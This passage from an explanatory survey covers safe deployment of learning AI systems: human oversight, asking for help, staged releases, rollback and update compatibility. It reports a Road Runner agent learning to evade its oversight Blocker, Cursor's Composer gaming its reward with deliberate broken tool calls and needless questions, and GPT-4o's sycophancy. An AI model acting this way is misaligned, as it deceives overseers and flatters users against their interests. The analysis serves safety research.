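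The Blocker for Pong also worked with other programs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe. The Road Runner version was less reliable. Dying at the right moment in that game lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points, so the program was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames it found one at the top edge of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to what it had been without oversight.

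The labour needed is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The program was a beginner. One that had already learned to avoid catastrophes might attempt one every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. Supervising a system this way therefore takes longer as the system improves. In a more complex game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

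Real assistants act much less often than Atari programs, but their records also accumulate slowly. If Friday proposed a harmful cancellation at one meeting in fifty, someone would have to check 6,000 meetings to collect 120 examples. At the planner's rate of about 400 meetings in three months, that would take almost four years. Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work, including learning from fewer examples, looking for catastrophes early in training, and consulting the person only when the system approaches something dangerous or new.

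### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The last suggestion requires the system to recognise what is new. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how this could work when some errors are permanent.

The researchers start with an agent that has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and once it tries one, it can't undo its choice. No method of learning by trial can guarantee a good result, so the researchers add a *mentor* who, whenever the agent asks, shows it what he or she would do.

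The main assumption, called *local generalisation*, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, let s be the present situation and s′ an earlier one in which the mentor gave advice. Then

|value in s of the mentor's action for s − value in s of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance between s and s′,

where "value" can be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.2, using the old advice adds at most two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure distances correctly.

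At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar situations in which it previously asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. It measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and follows the advice.
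4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving the learning method.

Whether a situation is familiar therefore depends on the action. Suppose Friday is about to cancel a meeting. Even if the user has chosen to delay many similar meetings, that doesn't make the situation familiar, because none of those choices shows that cancelling is safe.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks towards zero. They measure regret against the mentor, starting from the same situation, so an early disaster counts in full, along with everything the agent loses afterwards. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

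The rate of questions may fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constant factors, this allows questions on about 3% of a million steps for n = 1, and on 59% for n = 12, the number of attributes in Friday's decision trees. With n = 12, the share falls to 10% only after 10²⁶ steps. These are upper limits, and real situations may vary in fewer ways than the attributes suggest, but a user couldn't count on the questions becoming rare.

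Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it needs heavy computation and a mentor who is always available. A perfect measure of the distance between situations would amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones, which nobody has built. If the recorded features are nearly the same for a user who is reading and one who has left, the agent will treat the two situations as similar even though they call for different actions. The researchers think starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

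### Staying within an error limit while learning from reviews

A system can also learn from each answer so that it needs to ask fewer questions later. But the model then changes after every answer, so an earlier safety check may no longer apply. The reviewed cases are also a biased sample, because the system chose to ask about the ones it found hard.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method for yes-or-no decisions. An existing AI model first estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". CARE then uses a Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeOpt uses, to predict from earlier human answers how far a person would disagree with that estimate. A correction at one road junction can therefore change decisions at similar junctions. If CARE's corrected confidence is below a threshold, a person decides, and CARE learns from the answer.

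To set the threshold, CARE trains several versions of the model, each without some of the reviewed cases, and measures how confidently each version gets the omitted cases wrong. It weights the cases to account for how it selected them, much as importance sampling does. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at every step, the chance of a wrong final decision is at most ε, a limit the designer sets. The proof assumes that cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that reviewers are always right.

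They tested the method on four datasets. The table compares its results with those of *selective escalation* at an error limit of 5%. Selective escalation adjusts the AI's confidence threshold but doesn't improve the AI's decisions.

| Dataset | Decision | Sent to a person by CARE | Sent to a person by selective escalation | Final errors with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Will a car come within one second of a collision? | 26.6% | 50.3% | 4.36% |
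| HateBench, with eight AI detectors | Is this text hate speech? | 15.6–30.2% | 35.7–70.6% | 3.71–5.31% |
| iSafetyBench | Does this video show a workplace hazard? | 21.7% | 57.1% | 3.79% |
| ASIMOV | Should a robot carry out this instruction now? | 50.8% | 90.5% | 4.76% |

On nuPlan, CARE sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases to a person and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Over the same period, the error rate its model would have had without help fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. A stricter limit requires much more review. CARE sent 74.6% of nuPlan cases to a person with a limit of 1% and 12.4% with a limit of 10%.

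Zhang and colleagues write that errors stayed below every limit they tested, but some HateBench results slightly exceeded theirs. One detector had an error rate of 1.02% with a limit of 1%, and the highest rate with a limit of 5% was 5.31%. The experiments used approximations that the proof doesn't cover, so small excesses aren't surprising.

The limit also applies to all decisions together, including those a person makes, which count as free of error. On ASIMOV, the AI decided 49.2% of cases and made all the errors, so it was wrong in nearly 10% of the cases it decided alone, twice the stated limit. A designer who cares about those cases needs a separate limit for them. The limit also treats all mistakes alike, so cancelling a director's meeting would count the same as a needless five-minute delay.

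### Slow, tired and mistaken reviewers

No person reviewed cases during the CARE experiments. The "human" answers came from the datasets' labels or, for nuPlan, from a more detailed simulation, and were correct by definition. If reviewers got 10% of cases wrong, the error rate on ASIMOV would rise by about 5 percentage points to nearly 10%, even before CARE learned from the wrong answers.

Reviewer errors also make questions less valuable. In the earlier example, if the user's replies are wrong with probability e, asking and then acting costs

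2 + 0.6 × 100e + 0.4 × 100p,

where p is the probability that acting alone is wrong. This is cheaper than acting at once only if p is more than 3.3 percentage points higher than e. If the user is wrong 1% of the time, Friday should ask when its own risk of error is above 4.3%. If the user is tired and wrong 10% of the time, it should ask only above 13.3%. Frequent questions may themselves cause this fatigue, so the price of a question should include its effect on later answers. The 2 points in the example cover only the interruption.

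Saunders and colleagues saw reviewer mistakes first-hand, because two of them did the overseeing. After the Road Runner Blocker failed, they searched its 20,000 training frames for wrong labels by reviewing whole episodes and checking individual frames where the Blocker's output differed from the person's label. Correcting the wrong labels took 20 minutes, and after retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Checking for differences finds careless slips with little effort, but it misses errors that the Blocker has learned to repeat.

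A system needs different safeguards when its reviewers are slow. The human oversight stage in the Atari experiments worked only because the researchers could slow the games down. Saunders and colleagues note that some systems could instead block an unfamiliar action and let a person judge it later. This works for an email that can wait until the afternoon, but not for a meeting that starts in two minutes. In that case, Friday needs a delay or a safe default.

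Another remedy is to give the reviewer less to do. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method for robots in which a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. The person no longer has to monitor the robot constantly, but the second agent can make temporary errors too, and someone who rarely has to step in may be slow to notice them. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, which gives the system a negative reward when a person intervenes. It doesn't need the person's correction to be nearly optimal, so it suits reviewers who can see that something is going wrong but aren't sure what to do instead.

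### Systems that are confidently wrong

All the rules for asking fail if the system doesn't recognise its own mistakes. In the example, suppose Friday estimates its risk of error at 2% when it is really 20%. It acts at once, with a true expected loss of 20 points, although the loss from asking, delaying and asking again would be 8. Friday never asks the user, so it gets no answer that could correct its estimate.

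CARE corrects for overconfidence by comparing an AI model's confidence with the results of past reviews. On iSafetyBench, the model's direct rating of its own confidence was too high. With an error limit of 2.5%, selective escalation sent a share of cases to people that was 28 percentage points higher when it used this rating instead of a more accurate measure. CARE's share hardly changed, because it corrects the confidence along with the decision. Its final error rate rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the limit, but stayed below every limit tested on this dataset.

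Such a correction works only if people review enough cases to reveal the problem. One simple check, based on the random questions in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, is to ask about a few decisions even when the system is confident. If Friday makes 80 decisions a month on its own and the user checks a random 5% of them, that gives 12 checks in three months. If Friday's true error rate is 20%, there is a 73% chance that at least two of the 12 are wrong. If the error rate is 2%, that chance is about 2%, so two errors would be good evidence that Friday is overconfident.

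Random checks find rare errors too slowly. For an action such as cancelling a meeting with the division director, the user can instead set a rule that Friday must always ask and never act without a reply, however confident it is.

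## Releasing updates in stages, monitoring them and undoing them

An update can pass every test on recorded data and still go wrong when people start using it. Operators therefore often give a new version to a few users first and keep the old one ready to restore. OpenAI did both with a ChatGPT update in April 2025, yet it released a faulty model to everyone and had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

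OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Developers often tested small changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. Part of the training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

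The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, including those of behaviour.
- **An A/B test** suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it.
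- **Expert testers** talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A few testers had doubts about the update, but its results were good, and OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call".

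The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored it for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night, developers tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

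Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. However, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI's account is firm about what happened and much less certain about the cause.

| Established | Suspected |
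|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The ratings probably amplified the shift towards agreement |
| Each change had looked beneficial by itself | The changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination |
| Offline tests and the A/B test looked good | The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Some testers had doubts, and no release test measured sycophancy | Memory may make sycophancy worse in general (OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect) |

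OpenAI had sounded more certain on 29 April, when it said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. By 2 May it was calling its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI could have confirmed the role of the ratings by training the model again without them, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two versions. Neither account includes such a comparison. Three changes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and testing the old model and each change alone covers only four. OpenAI also tested the final combination, but not for sycophancy.

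According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might explain the flattery. This is weak evidence about the cause because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, so the differences may come from that fix.

OpenAI then promised several changes. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was indirect or came from testers' impressions. The company would also add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider an extra trial with volunteers, announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It announced these plans within about a week of the release,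 so they are evidence of its intentions rather than its later practice.

### A release procedure

A staged release needs most of its decisions before the first user gets the update:

1. **Choose the harm measures and the limit for each.** If the team sets the limits after seeing the results, it can easily explain away a bad one.
2. **Give the new version to a small random group.** A similar group should keep the old version over the same period, so that holidays or news events affect both.
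3. **Stop when a measure crosses its limit.** Testers should also be able to stop the release, because they may notice a problem that no measure covers.
4. **Keep the earlier version ready to run.** This includes the settings and user data it needs. The team should practise the switch before it has to do it in a hurry.
5. **Record what the new version did and to whom.** Without these records, the team can't repair the damage to individual users.
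6. **Enlarge the group in steps.** Each step should last long enough for the harm to show.

The rarer a harm is, the larger the first group needs to be. Suppose a harm affects 0.1% of users under the old version and 0.3% under the new one. A group of 10,000 users will then have about 30 cases instead of 10. If the operator stops the release at 20 cases, they will stop the harmful version about 98% of the time and a version as safe as the old one about 0.35% of the time.

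A group of 1,000 will have about 3 cases with the harmful version instead of 1, which is too few to tell the versions apart. Three or more cases would occur about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. To make false alarms as rare as in the larger group, the operator would have to wait for five cases, and would then catch the harmful version only 18% of the time.

Group size matters just as much if the operator doesn't know the old rate and compares two groups of equal size, one on each version. If the versions were equally harmful, 30 or more of 40 cases would come from the new version about once in 900 trials. With only four cases, three or more would come from the new version 31% of the time.

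Rarer harms need larger groups. If the rate rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000, the operator needs a group of a million users to expect 10 cases at the old rate and 30 at the new one. Staged release can't detect such changes in a service with ten users, like the Electric Elves, so its operator has to rely on bans and on asking people first. For a large service, even a big first group exposes far fewer people to harm than a full release. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% harms 20 more people in a group of 10,000 and a million more among 500 million.

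### Checking results as they arrive

To stop a harmful update early, an operator has to check the results repeatedly as they accumulate. But an ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator uses it once. The results fluctuate by chance, so each extra check is another opportunity to mistake a fluctuation for harm. With a typical test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, five evenly spaced checks raise the probability of at least one false alarm to about 14%, 20 checks to about 25%, and 100 checks to about 37%.

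Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix repeatedly applied statistical tests designed for a single use. This can send a team looking for faults that don't exist.

*Anytime-valid* sequential tests keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit however often the operator checks. One way to build such a test is to adapt the betting game from off-policy evaluation. In the example, the operator starts with a score of 1. For each user who suffers the harm, the score is multiplied by 0.003/0.001 = 3. For each user who does not, it is multiplied by 0.997/0.999 ≈ 0.998. If the true rate is still 0.1%, the average multiplier is

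0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1.

The score then has no tendency to grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The operator stops the release if it does, which works out as follows:

| Users so far | Cases needed to stop the release |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 23 |

A single check after 10,000 users, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, would need 19 cases to stop the release. The operator therefore gives up a little sensitivity at the end in return for being able to stop early. If the true rate is 0.3%, the test stops the release after about 4,000 users on average, when about 12 of them have been harmed. If the rate is 1%, it stops the release after fewer than 600 users.

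This form of the test requires a known old rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test that instead compares counts of events, such as errors, between versions running at the same time. This test allows the rate of events to vary over the day, such as when traffic rises in the evening.

Lindon and colleagues' test compares the whole range of results rather than only the average. For example, Netflix measures the delay between a user pressing play and the film starting. A new version might leave the average delay unchanged but make the longest delays longer, which would mostly affect people with slow connections. The test also stops once it shows that any difference is smaller than a tolerance the developer chose. Without this rule, a test of a harmless update would usually run forever.

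In one case at Netflix, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took about 11 seconds to detect a fault that prevented films from playing on several types of device. The previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

Continuous checking of whole distributions needs more data. With a single check of n users, the operator can estimate the share whose delay is below any given length to within

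√(ln(2/α) / (2n)),

where α is the accepted error rate. For continuous checking, Lindon and colleagues use

0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n).

With 10,000 users and α at 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points without continuous checking and 2.8 with it. Continuous checking therefore needs roughly four times as many users for the same precision. Both margins are far too wide to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points, so a count-based test is better for rare harms.

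Netflix can stop a release in seconds because its app automatically reports each delay in starting a video and each successful start. No comparable error report is generated when a chatbot flatters a user. Because flattery can earn thumbs-up ratings, a sequential test of those ratings might only have led OpenAI to approve the GPT-4o update sooner.

### Coding models that update every few hours

Most companies train on stored data and release a new model every few weeks or months. GitHub, for example, trains dozens of candidates a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. Each is tested offline, used by GitHub's staff and then tested in A/B experiments. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much more often and trains them on live users' responses. The published results come from Cursor itself.

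Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

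The model therefore does best by staying silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The training method needs responses to the model's current behaviour, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect new responses. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, they would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer that they don't want.

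Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can edit files and run commands, so its mistakes can do more damage. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions, turns them into rewards and uses these to adjust the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant decline. In A/B tests, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor doesn't give margins of error or the number of users, so readers can't tell how reliable these small gains are.

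Composer also learned to exploit its rewards in two ways:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

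Neither Cursor model was penalized for holding back. The reward for edit suggestions was meant to work this way, but the lack of a penalty created a loophole for an agent whose job is to write code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. The researchers treat each attempt to cheat as a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, which programmers can easily see, but less so for an edit with a hidden security flaw, which may stay in the code for months and count as a success all that time. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users really want, and the GPT-4o update shows that users can like a harmful change.

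Frequent releases create two further risks. The first is that a serious fault becomes more likely to reach users. A team that releases a version every five hours makes about 144 releases in 30 days. If each release has an independent 1% chance of letting a serious fault through, the chance that at least one does is about 76%. The second risk is that small declines accumulate. Lindon and colleagues mention this problem at Netflix. If a team compares each version only with the one before and overlooks a 0.5% decline each time, quality will fall by about half over 144 releases. The team can prevent this by also comparing every version with a fixed older one.

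### Fallback rules in the Oralytics trial

Oralytics learns far more slowly than Cursor's suggestion model and can do far less. It is an app and a toothbrush with sensors, for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging the person to brush well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each of whom took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. The trial involved about 11,000 decisions, about as many as Cursor's model handles in under three seconds. The algorithm updated a shared model every Sunday.

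The researchers registered the design before the trial and wanted to avoid improvised changes, so they specified three fallback rules in advance:

1. Every morning, the system prepares a schedule of messages for the next 70 days, which the app downloads when the participant opens it. If the app can't get a new schedule, it uses the last one it received.
2. If the system can't prepare a proper schedule, it decides on each message with a probability of 0.5.
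3. If data are missing or malformed, the system stores what it has but doesn't learn from it.

The system used all three rules. The algorithm's server went down twice, over two days each time, and the first rule applied to 23 participants in one failure and 24 in the other.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ranked problems as red, yellow or green. Red problems harm participants or make the data unusable, and need immediate repair. Yellow problems prevent the algorithm from learning or choosing as intended, for example because it can't get sensor data. Green problems need to be documented so that later analyses can allow for them. A good fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because participants still get a reasonable service while engineers fix the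 fault.

Early in the trial, staff noticed on a dashboard that very few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program hadn't waited long enough for the algorithm's schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. Trella and colleagues classify this as green because the fault lay outside the algorithm. That classification makes sense for analysing the algorithm, but the problem was red for participants who missed their messages.

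The researchers used similar rules in MiWaves, an app meant to help young adults reduce their cannabis use. On the first day of its trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm didn't receive the new list and gave one participant a decision meant for another. Later, the computer twice ran short of memory, which crashed the algorithm. The team added a memory alarm, which went off once before the trial ended. The researchers didn't detect an algorithm sending an unreasonable number of messages in either trial, so the problems came mainly from the surrounding software.

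The monitoring might not have caught a wrong lesson from noisy data. Trella and colleagues define a failure of learning as a technical fault, such as malformed input, and exclude causes such as a change in the users. They looked for wrong lessons after the Oralytics trial by simulating it 500 times on the assumption that messages had no effect in a particular situation, then comparing the algorithm's estimates in the simulations with those from the real trial.

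In the real trial, the algorithm came to favour evening messages for people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. This result stood out clearly from the simulations. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that morning messages worked for similar people who had received more messages, but the simulations without any effect produced much the same pattern, so this second result was probably due to chance.

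A limit on the algorithm's choices made such errors less serious. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the probability of sending a message always stayed within a range that excluded 0 and 1. The researchers chose this range mainly to make the data more useful, but it also meant that the algorithm could never completely stop a person's messages because it had learned something false.

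| | Cursor's Composer | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | As often as every five hours | Every week |
| Possible actions | Edit code, run commands, ask questions | Send a message or not |
| Main protection | Tests of each version before release | Limits and fallback rules for individual decisions |
| Faults reported | The model exploited gaps in its reward | Server failures, missing data and blank schedules |

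Random choice works as a fallback in Oralytics when something fails, because an unnecessary message does little harm. Where a wrong action could do more damage, the fallback should be the baseline policy. A coding agent, for example, can't pick between possible edits at random, and even for an office assistant, choosing at random whether to keep or cancel a meeting would be much worse than doing nothing.

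### Hostile users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and learned from the conversations. Within a day, users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, so learning was only part of the problem.

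A small random group of users is unlikely to reveal such an attack. If 50 out of 10 million users are hostile, a group of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Attackers may also wait for the public release, when they will have a larger audience. Operators therefore need testers who deliberately try to corrupt the system, and a limit on how much one account or a coordinated group can change what everyone else sees. Waiting before learning from feedback also helps, because the operator can then remove an attack before it reaches the model.

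### Repairing harm after a rollback

Rolling back a model does not undo harm to people who have already acted on its advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. The model replied with lines celebrating hunger. This test harmed no one, but someone who was really ill could have received the same answer before the old model was restored.

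Individual stories can't show how common such harm was. A New York Times article about people who "spiralled" after asking a chatbot questions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. But many people used other versions of ChatGPT before and after the faulty one, so a report of harm does not by itself show which version caused it.

Restoring the earlier version may also leave some of the damage in place. If an assistant saves notes about its users, the restored model might read notes from conversations in which the faulty version flattered them, and continue in the same tone. Ratings from those conversations could also enter the next round of training. A full rollback therefore has to deal with the notes and training data from the faulty period as well as the model.

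Repair means finding the people affected, telling them what went wrong and reversing what the system did. An office assistant can do much of this from its records, for example by restoring a cancelled meeting and notifying everyone invited. Repair is much harder for private conversations. OpenAI's two accounts include no plan to contact people who received harmful advice.

Finding those people automatically would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.2% of 500 million users received harmful advice, and a program detected 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 900,000 people correctly and almost 5 million by mistake, so only about 15% of the warnings would go to someone who needed one. A general notice that explains the fault and gives examples may be a better first step, with personal messages for the most serious cases.

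### Harms that look like success

Flattery is especially hard to monitor because it can harm users and raise ratings at the same time. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. All three can improve when a model becomes more agreeable, and heavier use may reflect dependence rather than a better service. A larger trial would have measured the same things more precisely without revealing the harm.

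One remedy is to ask the same users again after a few weeks, when they know how the advice turned out. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is similar. But waiting slows the release, users who had bad experiences may not respond, and those who have come to depend on flattery may still be satisfied with it.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of conversations, if users have agreed to this. If 0.3% of conversations are harmful and reviewers recognise every harmful one they read, a sample of 1,000 gives them about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They should read whole conversations, because a reply that looks supportive on its own can be part of a pattern of agreeing with everything the user says.

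## Keeping updates predictable for people who have adapted

An update can make a system more accurate and still leave its users worse off. People learn where a system tends to go wrong and check its work there. If an update changes where the errors occur, people check the wrong cases.

The Electric Elves project found that users were disconcerted when learning changed an agent's behaviour without warning, even where the new behaviour might have been better. For example, a user who knows that her agent, Friday, waits 20 minutes before moving a meeting can finish a phone call before replying. If Friday learns to move meetings after five minutes, it could move hers while she is still on the phone.

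One contribution to the 2002 symposium on safe learning agents defined an agent as safe if people can rely on their own idea of how it behaves and can predict how learning will change it. Most people expect learning to help, so they expect the agent to still solve every problem it could solve before. The researchers tested this with Blackbox, a successful planning program that learned rules to guide its search. When it learned in a way meant for agents that must use each lesson almost immediately, it solved far fewer problems.

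### A game with a fallible assistant

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may follow wrong advice that the old version would not have given.

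To measure the effect, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which they labelled objects as defective or not. An assistant called Marvin suggested a label for each object. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct label computed, which earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, for example every blue square.

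Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A player who knew exactly when to distrust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of players, the update only removed errors, and the team's results improved. Marvin might now be wrong about small blue squares, for example, instead of all blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the error pattern again.

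The payments show how large the loss can be. Suppose all of Marvin's errors move to objects the player has learned to trust, and she carries on as before. Out of every 100 objects, she accepts 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, which earns

0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

She would now do better to forget what she had learned and accept everything, which earns 1 cent per object.

The game is good evidence that a more accurate update can leave users worse off if it moves the system's errors, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Doctors can judge many cases for themselves, so they may notice wrong advice that the players could not recognise. The result also depends on the penalty, which the researchers set high to imitate high-stakes decisions.

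### Counting new errors

Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility score* of an update as

cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 930 right, but 40 of the new version's errors fall on cases the old one got right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
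| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 860/900, or 95.6%. A user who has learned the old errors perfectly checks those 100 cases and trusts the rest. With the old version, she catches every mistake. After the update, she misses 40, although the system makes 30 fewer mistakes overall. She also wastes time checking 70 cases that are now correct.

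The requirement from 2002 corresponds to a score of 100%, and ordinary training rarely comes close. Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The average compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

A new version with the lowest score, 40%, can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right in at most 62.5% of cases. The researchers measured improvement by how well the classifiers ranked cases by risk, so the new version may have ranked patients better and still given more wrong answers than the old one.

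### Training against new errors

Ordinary training ignores the previous version. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = L + λ × D,

where L is the usual loss for a case, and D equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, cases the old version got right count three times as much as the others. As λ rises, compatibility at first improves with little loss of performance, but high compatibility can be expensive.

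Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied the same problem in image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They measured the *negative flip rate*, which is new errors as a share of all cases (4% in the example above). New errors appeared even without a real update. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting points, were both right 78.3% of the time but disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

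Simply giving more weight to cases the old network got right, much as Bansal and colleagues do, barely helped. It reduced new errors from 6.4% to 5.7% on one set of images and raised them from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Yan and colleagues had more success with *focal distillation*, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. The extra loss for each image is

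(α + β if the old network was right, otherwise α) × distance between the two networks' outputs.

They usually set α to 1 and β to 5, so imitation counts six times as much on images the old network got right.

The table shows what this improved and made worse. The last column, calculated from their results, gives how many times worse a new error must be than an error both versions make for the method to be worthwhile.

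| Update | New errors, ordinary training → focal distillation | All errors, ordinary training → focal distillation | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% | 1.04 |
| Larger network | 4.89% → 2.92% | 25.85% → 26.53% | 1.35 |
| Larger network and more training data | 3.56% → 2.44% | 23.81% → 27.90% | 4.65 |

In the first case, even a slight preference for familiar errors over new ones justifies the method. In the last case, the method prevents about 1 new error per 100 images but increases total errors by 4 per 100. Averaging 16 networks in each version reduced new errors to 1.7% without this loss of accuracy, but it takes many times as much computation.

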